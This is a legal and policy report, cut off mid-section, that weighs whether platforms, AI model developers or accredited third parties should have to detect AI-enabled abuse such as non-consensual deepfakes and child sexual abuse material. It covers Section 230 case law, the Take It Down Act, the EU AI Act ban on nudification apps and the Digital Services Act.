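# Who should have the duty to detect AI-enabled abuse: platforms, model developers or accredited third parties

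## What a duty to detect is, and who could hold it

A duty to detect AI-enabled abuse is a legal obligation to look for it. The abuse consists of using an artificial intelligence system to harm other people, for example by making sexual images of someone without their consent, running a fraud or planning an act of violence. Several organisations are usually involved, and the duty could fall on one or more of them. One company trained the model, another may have built the app around it, and a third runs the social network where the result ends up. Outside experts, such as child-protection hotlines, report the abuse they come across.

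Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written many rules about what a company must do once it knows of illegal material, but far fewer that require it to look for that material. The question of who should have to look, if anyone, has become more pressing as image generators have spread, because many of the older tools for finding abuse depend on recognising pictures that somebody has already seen.

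### Five duties that debate runs together

A politician who wants technology companies to do more about abusive images may have any of five obligations in mind.

In the strict sense, a duty to detect obliges a company to search material that nobody has complained about. The company needs software to scan uploads, prompts or generated images, staff to check what the software flags, and a lawful basis for inspecting what users send. The search can be as narrow as comparing uploaded images with a list of known illegal files, or as broad as examining everything users post for anything unlawful. The broad version is general monitoring, which EU law forbids member states from requiring intermediaries to do.

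A duty to assess a notice starts only when someone reports an item. The company must offer a way to complain, read the complaint and decide whether to act on it. It does not have to search for anything in advance. The decision can still be hard. For example, a reviewer looking at a reported nude has to work out whether it shows a real person and whether that person consented. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, relies heavily on this procedure, which lawyers call notice and action.

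A duty to remove applies once content has been found or reported. According to *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026), a US Federal Trade Commission guide for victims, platforms covered by the Take It Down Act must give people a way to report intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, and must remove the images and any copies within 48 hours. A platform cannot delete copies without finding them, so even a removal duty can require a little searching.

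A duty to report requires whoever holds it to send information to an authority. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they know about to the CyberTipline, a channel run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to OpenAI, a report may contain details of the user and the child as well as the illegal file, and NCMEC reviews it and sends it to the police. The company therefore has to keep usable records. NCMEC received more than 20 million reports in 2024, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). US companies have no comparable duty to report intimate images of adults.

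A duty to design, finally, requires a company to build its product so that abuse is harder, before any abuse has occurred. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added such a duty to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Companies may not market an AI system whose purpose is to make CSAM, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. They also may not market a general-purpose system if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, adding filters, detecting abuse and setting up a notice procedure. A duty to design can therefore overlap with a duty to search, since a company that installs an abuse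 detector to satisfy a design rule has begun to search.

The EU ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Minnesota has also banned nudification technology, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt and dislikes such apps, considers the Minnesota statute far too broad and probably unconstitutional. Testing the safeguards raises a separate legal problem, because US law makes it illegal to stress-test a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). The EU regulation allows legitimate testing where national law provides a defence.

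### The layers of an AI service

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the path from silicon chip to harm into seven stages. For the question of detection, five layers are enough, which together make up what the industry calls the AI stack. The bottom layer is computing, where Nvidia designs chips and Amazon Web Services rents out machines that run on such chips. Model developers, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train models and release them or sell access to them. A deployer, which might be a small photo-editing business, builds a product on a model, often one that another company made. A distribution platform like Instagram stores and spreads what people post. The top layer is the user, who decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

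One company can occupy several layers. Google rents out computing, trains models, offers them to the public in its Gemini app and owns YouTube. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise lawmakers to regulate each role in bringing about a harm, whichever organisation plays it. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction in a letter to US senators that gave its figures for early 2024. The company wrote that it was not a social media platform and that developers of generative AI had different tools available against abuse.

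Some developers publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download. Deployers can run these open-weight models on whatever machines they choose without the developer knowing.

App stores and accredited third parties could also hold a duty to detect. App stores decide which apps reach a phone. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reported that, when the ban took effect, the European Commission demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep apps that make non-consensual sexual images from spreading on their services. Accredited third parties supply no part of the technology. The Digital Services Act lets national regulators appoint trusted flaggers, expert bodies whose notices platforms must handle with priority.

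In the EU AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, so a photo-editing business can be a provider even if it licenses its model from another company. A "deployer" in the Act is someone who uses the system, but elsewhere, and in this report, the term means the business that builds the product.

### How companies look for abuse

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known illegal files. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, which would make evasion trivial, so companies use perceptual hashes, which are the same or similar for pictures that look alike. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the usual steps in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. The software shrinks the picture to a standard size, extracts features such as changes in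 brightness, converts them into a string of digits and measures how far that string is from each entry on a list of known hashes. A small enough distance counts as a match. According to Thorn, a US non-profit that makes detection tools, the lists cover material that someone has already confirmed as CSAM. This worked well while the same images circulated repeatedly, a few hundred thousand of them by the estimate that Kelley and colleagues cite. A newly generated image has no entry to match. Once a person has confirmed it as CSAM, its hash can join a list, and NCMEC now offers one for AI-generated CSAM, but the method can only catch later postings of that image.

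Classifiers fill part of that gap. A classifier is a program, trained on labelled examples, that estimates the likelihood that a new image or text belongs to a prohibited category. The company sets a threshold and either blocks each item that scores above it or sends it to a reviewer. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more innocent material. The company can also run classifiers on prompts, which lets it stop a request before any image exists. Classifiers are weak on facts that the file does not contain. They cannot establish whether the woman in a picture agreed to it, and their estimate of whether she is seventeen or nineteen is only a guess.

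Those questions are left to human account review, in which trained staff look at the flagged item and the rest of the account, including earlier requests, other uploads and signs that a banned user has returned. They then decide whether to dismiss the flag, close the account or file a report. OpenAI says that its experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it. Runway, which makes video and image models, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that its staff check every flag by hand. It sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. Review is slow and expensive, and it exposes staff to distressing material. Reviewers also need to know whose account to review. A developer that sells access to its model deals with the app company and may not know who the app's customers are. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for businesses that use its models, asks them to attach a safety identifier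 to each request, a stable code that represents one user without revealing a name.

### One photograph, followed through the stack

In a hypothetical case, a student uploads an ordinary photograph of a classmate to an image-editing app and asks for a version without clothes. The small company that owns the app passes the photograph and the instruction to an image model that another company trained and runs. The app returns the altered picture, and the student posts it on a social network.

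When the photograph is uploaded, the deployer is the only company involved. Searching the photograph would find nothing, because it shows a clothed teenager and matches no list. The abuse comes from combining the photograph with the instruction, so a duty to search would help only if it covered prompts. The deployer could also have a duty to design, which it might meet by refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph.

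The request then reaches the model developer. A design duty fits here, since the developer can train the model to refuse and can filter its output. A duty to search could also apply, covering both the request and the result. If a filter catches the attempt, the developer might follow OpenAI's stated practice, which is to report attempts to make CSAM, tell the app company about the offending user, and cut off the app if the company lets a persistent pattern continue. If the deployer instead runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the request never reaches the developer, and only a design duty that applied before release could have bound the developer. The cloud company that rents out the machines could plausibly have to assess a notice about its customer.

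Real services resemble this second version. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the sites relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google. When ten sites were tested with a photorealistic picture of a fictional person, none refused it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. Using a fictional person was ethically sound, but it limits the finding because the EU ban protects identifiable people. How the sites handle a photograph of a real classmate remains unproven, though their main visible safeguard was a box for the user to tick.

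Once the student posts the picture, the platform could hold the duty to search for it. Hash matching will miss the picture, so the platform would need a classifier, and if it permits adult nudity, the classifier would have to distinguish this nude from lawful ones. When the classmate finds the picture and complains, or a trusted flagger complains for her, the platform has a notice to assess and, if the Take It Down Act applies, 48 hours to remove the picture. Hash matching then becomes useful because the platform has a confirmed image and can search for copies.

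Whether anyone must report the picture to NCMEC depends on the classmate's age. If she is seventeen, it may well count as CSAM, and under US law any company in the chain that provides an online service and learns of the picture could have to file a report. No company has to report it if she is nineteen. The student may have committed a crime, but no proposal for a duty to detect places that duty on offenders.

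### Five measures of performance

An arrangement's coverage is the share it finds of all the abuse passing through a service. It is the hardest of the measures to obtain, because nobody knows the total. Runway's 516 reports could represent nearly all the abuse on its service or a small part of it.

Speed is the time between the abuse and the response. A legal deadline may start running only after the harm has begun. The 48 hours in the Take It Down Act, for example, run from the request for removal, by which time the picture may have spread around the victim's school. A filter that blocks the request to generate the picture prevents it from being made, so there is nothing to remove.

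Precision is the share of flagged items that are abuse, and it can be low even when a tool seems accurate. Suppose a platform screens ten million pictures, of which 1,000 are abusive, using a classifier that catches 90 per cent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It will flag 900 abusive pictures and about 10,000 innocent ones, so its coverage is 90 per cent but its precision is only about 8 per cent (900 out of 10,900). Hash matching should be much more precise, but by how much is uncertain. The European Commission has repeated an estimate of one false match in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used tool, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel know of no independent and rigorous test that confirms it.

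The cost of detection includes software and reviewers' wages. An amount that a large platform would hardly notice could put a small app company out of business. Other people also bear some of the burden, and who bears it matters as much as its size. Careless reporting makes more work for NCMEC and the police, who must sort through the reports. Victims have to search for the abuse themselves if the system relies on notices, while scanning takes some privacy from every user.

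A person's chance of contesting a mistake depends on learning of the decision, receiving reasons and being able to reach someone who can reverse it. The person affected may be a user who lost an account over a family photograph, or a victim whose complaint the platform rejected.

### The competing positions

Lawyers have a general rule that responsibility should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein consider the rule a useful starting point but concede that reasonable people will disagree about who that party is. People disagree about detection in five main ways.

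- The law should oblige nobody to search, and should leave detection to voluntary effort, as the United States has largely done alongside Section 230, the 1996 rule that shields online services from liability for what their users post.
- Platforms should hold the duty, because they store the material and spread it.
- Model developers should hold it, because they can stop an abusive picture before it exists.
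- Accredited experts should do the looking, and companies should have to act promptly on what they report.
- Each layer should hold the part of the duty that it is able to perform.

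## The case against a legal duty to search, and the record of Section 230

The argument for leaving detection voluntary rests on incentives. If a service is liable for illegal material it knows about, a cautious company will open fewer files, because it cannot claim to have missed anything its reviewers have seen. If the service is liable for illegal material it fails to find, it has good reason to search, but also to delete anything doubtful. It can be held liable for each abusive picture it leaves up, but loses very little by removing a lawful one, because the loss falls on the person who posted it.

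People who accept this argument want the law to target whoever made or posted the abuse, and to let services search as much as they like without adding to their legal risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, defends the current law in its public leaflet *Section 230* (2025) on the same principle, that people are responsible for their own actions and statements. The United States has roughly followed this principle since 1996, so there are thirty years of results to judge it by.

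### The rulings that Congress wanted to undo

American defamation law traditionally treated publishers and distributors differently. A publisher, such as a newspaper that prints a defamatory letter, can be liable as if it had written the letter, while a distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what was in the book. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor. CompuServe won because it had not reviewed the disputed newsletter before subscribers could read it and had no reason to know of the statements in it.

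Its competitor Prodigy moderated more carefully and lost in court. Prodigy marketed itself to families, and it had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive words and "board leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud in a share offering. The firm sued. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy's editorial control made it a publisher, liable even for posts its staff had not read. The firm's leaders later pleaded guilty to fraud.

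After these two cases, a lawyer could sensibly have advised an online service to stop moderating. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (August 2026, on FindLaw) that services that voluntarily removed some offensive posts became liable for the ones they missed. This gave them a "perverse incentive" to remove nothing. Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996 to end that incentive.

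### What the two paragraphs of Section 230(c) do

Paragraph (c)(1) is one 26-word sentence. It begins "No provider or user of an interactive computer service", according to the official text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service. That phrase covers social networks, web hosts and internet access companies, as well as ordinary people who pass on what others wrote.

The sentence continues "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker", and most of the litigation concerns these words. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc*, Judge Danielle Forrest (2025) explained how the Ninth Circuit applies them. A publisher reviews material, perhaps edits it, and decides whether to publish or withdraw it. The court looks at the legal duty behind a claim. If the defendant could fulfil that duty only by monitoring or removing what other people post, the claim treats it as a publisher and fails.

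The protection covers only "information provided by another information content provider", so a company that helps to create or develop the material is not protected for it. In *Fleites v. MindGeek* (2025), a federal court in California denied Pornhub's owner this defence because the plaintiff alleged that the company had reviewed, tagged, optimised and re-uploaded videos of her. Whether an AI system's own output counts as information from "another" is in dispute.

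Paragraph (c)(2) of *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996) addresses the Prodigy ruling more directly. Its first half protects a service from liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access" to material that the service considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The test is the service's own opinion, so a service can misjudge a picture in good faith and still not be liable. The second half protects companies that give others the technical means to block material, such as parental-control software.

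Neither paragraph of Section 230(c) makes protection conditional on searching. A company that spends nothing on detection has the same protection under (c)(1) as one that employs thousands of reviewers. Congress removed a penalty for searching without adding an incentive to search, and most of what critics dislike about the law follows from that omission.

Section 230 also stops states and cities from creating a duty to search. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes two cases involving the home-rental site Airbnb that show how far this restriction extends. Clark County, Nevada, required rental platforms to verify, monitor and deactivate listings, and conceded in court that this was a duty to monitor. The judge accepted Airbnb's Section 230 challenge. A New Orleans ordinance survived because it only barred Airbnb from taking a fee for booking an unregistered property,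 and Airbnb could still leave unlawful listings online. Goldman, a law professor and one of Section 230's best-known defenders, finds the distinction unconvincing because the practical way to comply is to check the listings.

In *Amy v. Apple* (2025), people who appear in CSAM sued Apple for not using NeuralHash, a hash-matching system, or any other tool to find known images of them on its servers. The court rejected the claims, partly because of Section 230 and partly because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged what Apple knew. Matching known images is the easiest kind of detection, so the ruling makes it unlikely that product-liability law can be used to require the harder kinds. In July 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a Texas law that would have made platforms monitor and filter content. In *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, written for the American Enterprise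 Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) welcomed the result but warned that Judge James Ho's dissent would undermine Section 230.

### Zeran, and material that a service already knows about

Section 230 plainly ended newspaper-style liability for online services. It was less clear whether the law had also ended bookshop-style liability, and the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, soon took up that question in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997).

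In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran complained and AOL removed the advertisement, but new ones appeared. At the worst point, he received an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for reacting too slowly and for failing to screen out the later posts. He argued that a company that knows of a harmful post should be liable for it, like a bookshop that knows what it is selling.

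The court held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so (c)(1) protects a service even after it has received a complaint. Its reasoning resembled the argument about incentives. If complaints could make a service liable, a large service would have to investigate each one and make a quick legal judgement, and deleting the post would always be safer. Anyone who disliked a post could get it removed by complaining. Screening posts would also make the company liable more often, because it would know about more of them. Other courts largely followed *Zeran*.

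Critics reply that Congress wrote "publisher or speaker" and left distributors out. NCMEC's *Brief of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children* (2026), filed in the Supreme Court in support of the plaintiffs in the Twitter case, argues that (c)(1) removed strict liability for material that a service published without knowing about it, and that beyond this Congress protected only Good Samaritans who take harmful material down. This is a plausible reading of the text, but defenders can answer that Congress has amended Section 230 since 1997 without overturning *Zeran*.

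The Twitter case shows the harm the *Zeran* rule can allow. A trafficker posing as a classmate persuaded a 13-year-old boy and his friend to send nude pictures over Snapchat, then blackmailed them into making more. A video of the images later appeared on Twitter and circulated around their school. The boy and his mother both reported it, and he sent identification. According to the complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, Twitter answered that it had reviewed the posts, found no violation of its policies and would take no further action. The posts drew more than 150,000 views. Twitter removed them nine days after the first report, after the Department of Homeland Security stepped in.

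Forrest held that Section 230 barred the claims that Twitter had profited from trafficking, failed to block the video while reviewing it and helped people find such material through search. She let two other claims go ahead. One was that Twitter had failed to report the video promptly to NCMEC, which a company can do without monitoring or deleting anything. The other concerned its complaint system, which made CSAM harder to report than other material and did not cover private messages. Twitter could improve that system without looking at anyone's posts.

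For the reporting claim, the evidence of Twitter's knowledge was its own statement that it had reviewed the posts, and the boys did not argue that it had to review complaints at all. A company that left its complaints unread might have been in a stronger position, which is the incentive that defenders of voluntary detection warn about.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the boys' appeal on 18 May 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). Their lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, asked in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Child Exploitation Case Against Twitter (X)* (2026) whether the country really allows corporations to commit federal crimes.

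### Federal crimes, trafficking and the 48-hour rule

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so in principle prosecutors can charge a platform that knowingly distributes CSAM, just as they can charge a person. Federal law also lets victims of this crime sue, but the Ninth Circuit has held that Section 230 bars such suits against platforms for hosting what others post. The two boys therefore depend on a prosecutor deciding to act. Section 230 also has exceptions for intellectual property and the privacy of communications.

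In 2018, Congress added an exception for sex trafficking through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). It lets victims bring federal civil claims against platforms, and lets states prosecute them, where the underlying conduct amounts to the federal crime of sex trafficking. That crime includes knowingly benefiting from a trafficking venture. Under the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of the exception, a victim must show that the company actively furthered the venture and benefited as a result. A website does not take part in the venture by knowingly ignoring trafficking while earning advertising revenue across the whole site. In the Twitter case, leaving a known video online did not meet the test.

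FOSTA did change behaviour elsewhere. Within days of its passage through Congress, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its entire personals section, saying it could not risk its other services. The exception took away a lawful way for many people to meet and did not help the two boys.

The Take It Down Act leaves the text of Section 230 unchanged. Its criminal part prohibits knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. A victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about a platform that ignores a request, but the act gives the victim no right to sue the platform.

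The FTC moved quickly at first. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that the agency wrote to at least 15 companies on 11 May to remind them of the deadline. It opened a complaints website on 19 May and the next day sent warning letters about apparent breaches, which were not formal findings, to a dozen companies it did not name. According to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the agency is investigating violations and can seek $53,088 for each one. In late September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline. The agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the act so far.

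Lack of proof is unlikely to be the obstacle. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down*, another law firm's guide, points out that a platform breaks the law simply by failing to publish instructions for requesting removal. A single complaint can also be enough proof if it shows that the victim made a valid request and the image is still up.

The size of the penalty makes false requests a serious concern. If a reviewer thinks a request has only a 1 per cent chance of being valid, refusing it still carries an expected penalty of about $530, assuming the FTC would catch every breach and seek the full amount. One picture seldom earns a platform close to that much. The act protects companies that remove material in good faith, sets no penalty of its own for a false request and gives the person who posted the picture no right of appeal. It also does not require platforms to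 publish how many requests they receive or refuse, so outsiders will find it hard to measure how often the system is abused.

The short deadline may also encourage searching. The act requires reasonable efforts to find identical copies of a reported image. The law firm Orrick considers it unclear which efforts are reasonable, and its advice to clients includes proactive detection.

### Reporting without a duty to search

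Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. In 2024, the REPORT Act extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Section 2258A also provides that services do not have to monitor their users or search for violations. NCMEC accepts that platforms have no obligation to search what users post.

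A report usually begins with a hash match, a classifier's flag that a reviewer has checked, or a complaint. The company then files the report through the CyberTipline. The law lets the company decide much of what the report includes, even the user's identity and location, so reports may range from a name and an address to almost nothing police can use. The company must preserve what it reported so that investigators can obtain it later.

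NCMEC then works out where the offence took place and which police force should get the report, and flags cases in which a child may be in immediate danger. In the United States, many reports go to regional task forces that specialise in crimes against children, and investigators typically need a warrant or another court order to obtain the rest of the account's contents. They may find an abuser with access to a child, or only someone who forwarded an old picture.

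Once NCMEC staff have confirmed at least three times that a file is CSAM, NCMEC adds the file's hash to a list that it shares with companies that want it. The list had nearly 10 million entries by December 2024. It lets one company's discovery help many others, but only if they choose to use it. NCMEC also notifies the host when it learns that CSAM is on a public website.

Whether a search is voluntary also matters in court. If the government compels a company to search, defendants can argue that the company acted as a government agent and that the evidence should be excluded under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Riana Pfefferkorn argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) that the FTC's settlement with Aylo, Pornhub's owner, had created this problem.

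### What voluntary detection has achieved

A few large companies search extensively and file most of the millions of reports that reach the CyberTipline each year. They have no legal duty to search, which supports the claim that companies will search if searching does not add to their liability. But how much other companies search depends on their goodwill. Of the CSAM notices that NCMEC sent to X, formerly Twitter, 72 per cent concerned material that other companies had reported. Until January 2026, X had not joined the NCMEC programme that lets young people submit hashes of their own intimate pictures.

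Removal speed varies just as widely. NCMEC sent more than 89,000 notices to over 780 platforms in 2024, most of them about CSAM. Some companies removed the material within an hour, while others took nearly 12 days on average. About 73 per cent of the CSAM notices led to removal, but about 40 per cent of the companies that received one left at least some material up throughout the 12 days that NCMEC monitors it. NCMEC published these figures in a brief that argued for more liability, but they come from its own records, and nobody else has as full a view of the notices and removals.

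NCMEC takes the 27 per cent as proof that companies need the threat of civil suits. But knowingly keeping such material online is already a federal crime, and Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions. According to NCMEC, nobody has ever brought an enforcement action against a platform for failing to report. Defenders of Section 230 can fairly say that the government has barely used the remedies it has. Victims want the right to sue because they cannot force the government to act.

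There is little evidence on precision. NCMEC's repeated checks should keep errors on its hash list rare, but companies do not have to publish how often their classifiers flag innocent material. Goldman predicts in *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230* that companies will remove virtually every item that draws a CSAM complaint, even if it is lawful, because keeping it risks prosecution. His prediction is hard to reconcile with Twitter's answer to the two boys and with the notices that companies ignored, although it may well hold for companies with cautious lawyers.

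Mistakes are hard to contest, whether a platform leaves material up or takes it down. Section 230 blocks claims by victims who want a picture removed, and usually also claims by users who want a picture or an account restored. In a 2025 case that Goldman summarises, a man complained to LinkedIn about another member's accusations, and LinkedIn left the accusations up and suspended him. He sued over both decisions and lost. Companies may offer appeals, but the law does not require them to.

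The firms that decide how much to search also bear few of the consequences when they miss something. NCMEC has received more than 900 CyberTipline reports about the images of the two boys in the Twitter case, the latest in March 2026, about six years after Twitter took the posts down. A victim in their position has to keep finding the images and asking each new host to remove them.

### Recommendation algorithms and the newest rulings

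Courts have begun to narrow Section 230 without waiting for Congress. The Third Circuit went furthest on users' content in *Anderson v. TikTok*, decided in August 2024. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the challenge to her. Her mother's claims would have failed under earlier decisions because another user had made the video.

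The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court opinion from the previous month, which treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. The court held that if the feed is TikTok's own expression, it is not only information from somebody else, so (c)(1) does not cover it. The judges added that the result might have differed if the girl had found the video through a search. Judge Paul Matey, who wrote separately, would also have allowed claims over videos that TikTok kept hosting despite knowing they were dangerous, which amounts to rejecting *Zeran*.

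Defenders reply that choosing and arranging other people's work is what publishers do, so a law that protects publishing must protect it. The Fourth Circuit agreed in 2025 when it rejected a suit against Meta by a survivor of the 2015 church shooting in Charleston, whose lawyers blamed Facebook's algorithm for making the gunman more extreme. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the case. A family can therefore bring such a claim in Philadelphia but not in Charleston.

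*Anderson* comes closer than any other ruling to creating a duty to search, though the judges did not describe it that way. A platform that can be held liable for what it recommends can either check videos before recommending them or stop recommending them. Checking them means screening an enormous number of lawful videos to find a few deadly ones, which creates the precision problem again on a large scale.

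Other recent cases concern product design. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed social media addiction for her depression, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). The next month the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's case over Instagram's allegedly addictive features continue because the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from what users posted, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). A company can change an endless feed without reading anyone's messages, so these cases press platforms to change their designs but do little to make them detect abuse.

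In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give a company the right to avoid a trial. Trial judges can still dismiss a weak case at the start, but a company that loses its early motion generally has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Cope (2026), in the EFF article *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected that services large and small will have more trouble escaping suits over users' speech. Masnick went further in a post collected in Masnick and Beadon, *Section 230*, arguing that the whole value of the law lies in ending bogus cases as early as possible, before legal fees force a service to give in.

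That argument is strongest for small services. Meta can afford years of litigation, but a volunteer-run forum may delete a lawful post as soon as it receives a lawyer's letter. The argument is a weaker reason to exempt a company as large as Twitter from civil liability for a video that its staff had examined.

### Proposals to repeal or rewrite the law

Section 230 has critics in both parties. Some liberals blame it for letting platforms ignore extremism, while conservatives have complained that it protects companies that censor them. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wanted the Supreme Court to hear the case of a student whose teacher had used Snapchat to abuse him. According to Education Week's *Student Says Snapchat Enabled Teacher's Abuse. Supreme Court Won't Hear His Case* (2024), Thomas protested that the Court was refusing to decide whether platforms can be responsible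 "for their own misconduct".

In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. Its supporters hope the deadline will force the industry to negotiate a replacement. Fight for the Future's *Bad Internet Bills* opposes any such "sunset" and warns that it would lead to censorship. *Section 230 as a redline*, from Senator Warner's office, proposes a narrower change. It would remove protection for speech that a company is paid to carry, and would make the company prove that it qualifies for protection. The exception for paid speech would cover fraudulent advertisements, including ones made with AI, but not a picture that a student posts for free.

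Repealing Section 230 would not by itself require anyone to search. Courts would probably return to asking what a service knew, in part because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a state may not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without showing that the seller knew what was in it. A service that searched would know more than one that did not, so searching would increase its legal risk, as moderating did for Prodigy. Congress could prevent this by keeping the protection for services that search in good faith, or by requiring services to search. NCMEC wants victims to be able to sue over material that a platform knows about, and separately notes that Congress could also require platforms to try to detect the rest.

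## The case for platforms, and the record of the Digital Services Act

The case for giving platforms the duty to detect abuse starts from their control over how widely content spreads. A fake nude on one student's phone is already an abuse, but it does far more damage once everyone in the victim's year has seen it. A fraudulent advertisement earns nothing until people see it. The platform decides whether a post stays visible, whom the algorithm shows it to and whether an advertisement runs.

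Platforms also see content regardless of which model made it. Someone can post a picture on Instagram whether they made it with an open-weight model at home, out of reach of any developer's filter, with a commercial app or with ordinary editing software. A duty on Instagram would cover all three, and nobody would have to prove that AI was involved. The platform also has evidence that the file does not contain, such as the age of the account, the number of near-identical advertisements it has bought and complaints from other users. In fraud cases, this evidence is often more telling than the picture.

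A regulator can also supervise a few dozen very large platforms much more easily than thousands of small apps, many of them run anonymously from abroad.

The argument is weaker for harm that happens before or outside publication. A blackmailer can harm a victim by sending them a fake nude in an encrypted message, which the platform cannot read. Even for public posts, the platform acts only after the image exists.

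The European Union has built most of its law on online abuse around platforms but has refused to make them search everything. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other services since February 2024, is a good test of how much detection a legislature can get without requiring it.

### Knowledge, voluntary searching and the ban on general monitoring

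Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) exempts a hosting company from liability for what users upload, as long as the company has no actual knowledge that the material is illegal. Once the company knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts expeditiously to remove or block the material. A company facing a claim for damages also loses the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

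EU law has kept the bookshop rule that the American court rejected in *Zeran*. If the two boys in the Twitter case had lived in Europe, the company would very probably have lost its exemption from liability when its staff reviewed the video and left it up. The boys would still have needed a national law to sue under, because the DSA determines only when a host is exempt. Each member state decides what a host without the exemption owes.

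The knowledge must concern a specific item, so Facebook does not lose its exemption for a particular scam just because it knows that its platform carries scams. This discourages hosts from searching, since a host that never looks does not acquire such knowledge.

Article 7 reduces this disincentive without removing it. A host that searches voluntarily, diligently and in good faith does not lose the exemption solely for doing so. But the protection does not cover what the host finds. If a reviewer opens an illegal picture and wrongly leaves it online, the company may well have actual knowledge of that picture. In the United States, Section 230 would usually protect the company from civil claims even then. On paper, European hosts have a weaker reason to search than American ones, but a much stronger reason to act on what they find.

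Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars authorities from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users store or to look actively for signs of illegal activity, but narrower orders remain possible. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), which concerned insults to an Austrian politician, the EU Court of Justice allowed national courts to order the removal of posts identical to one they had already found illegal. They could also order the removal of posts with an equivalent message, as long as Facebook could find them with automated tools and did not have to make its own legal assessment.

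That boundary is close to the technical one between hash matching and classifiers. A court can order a platform to find copies of a known fake nude. An order to find every new fake nude would very likely breach Article 8, because the platform would have to examine all users' pictures and judge each suspicious one.

### Notices, reasons and threats to life

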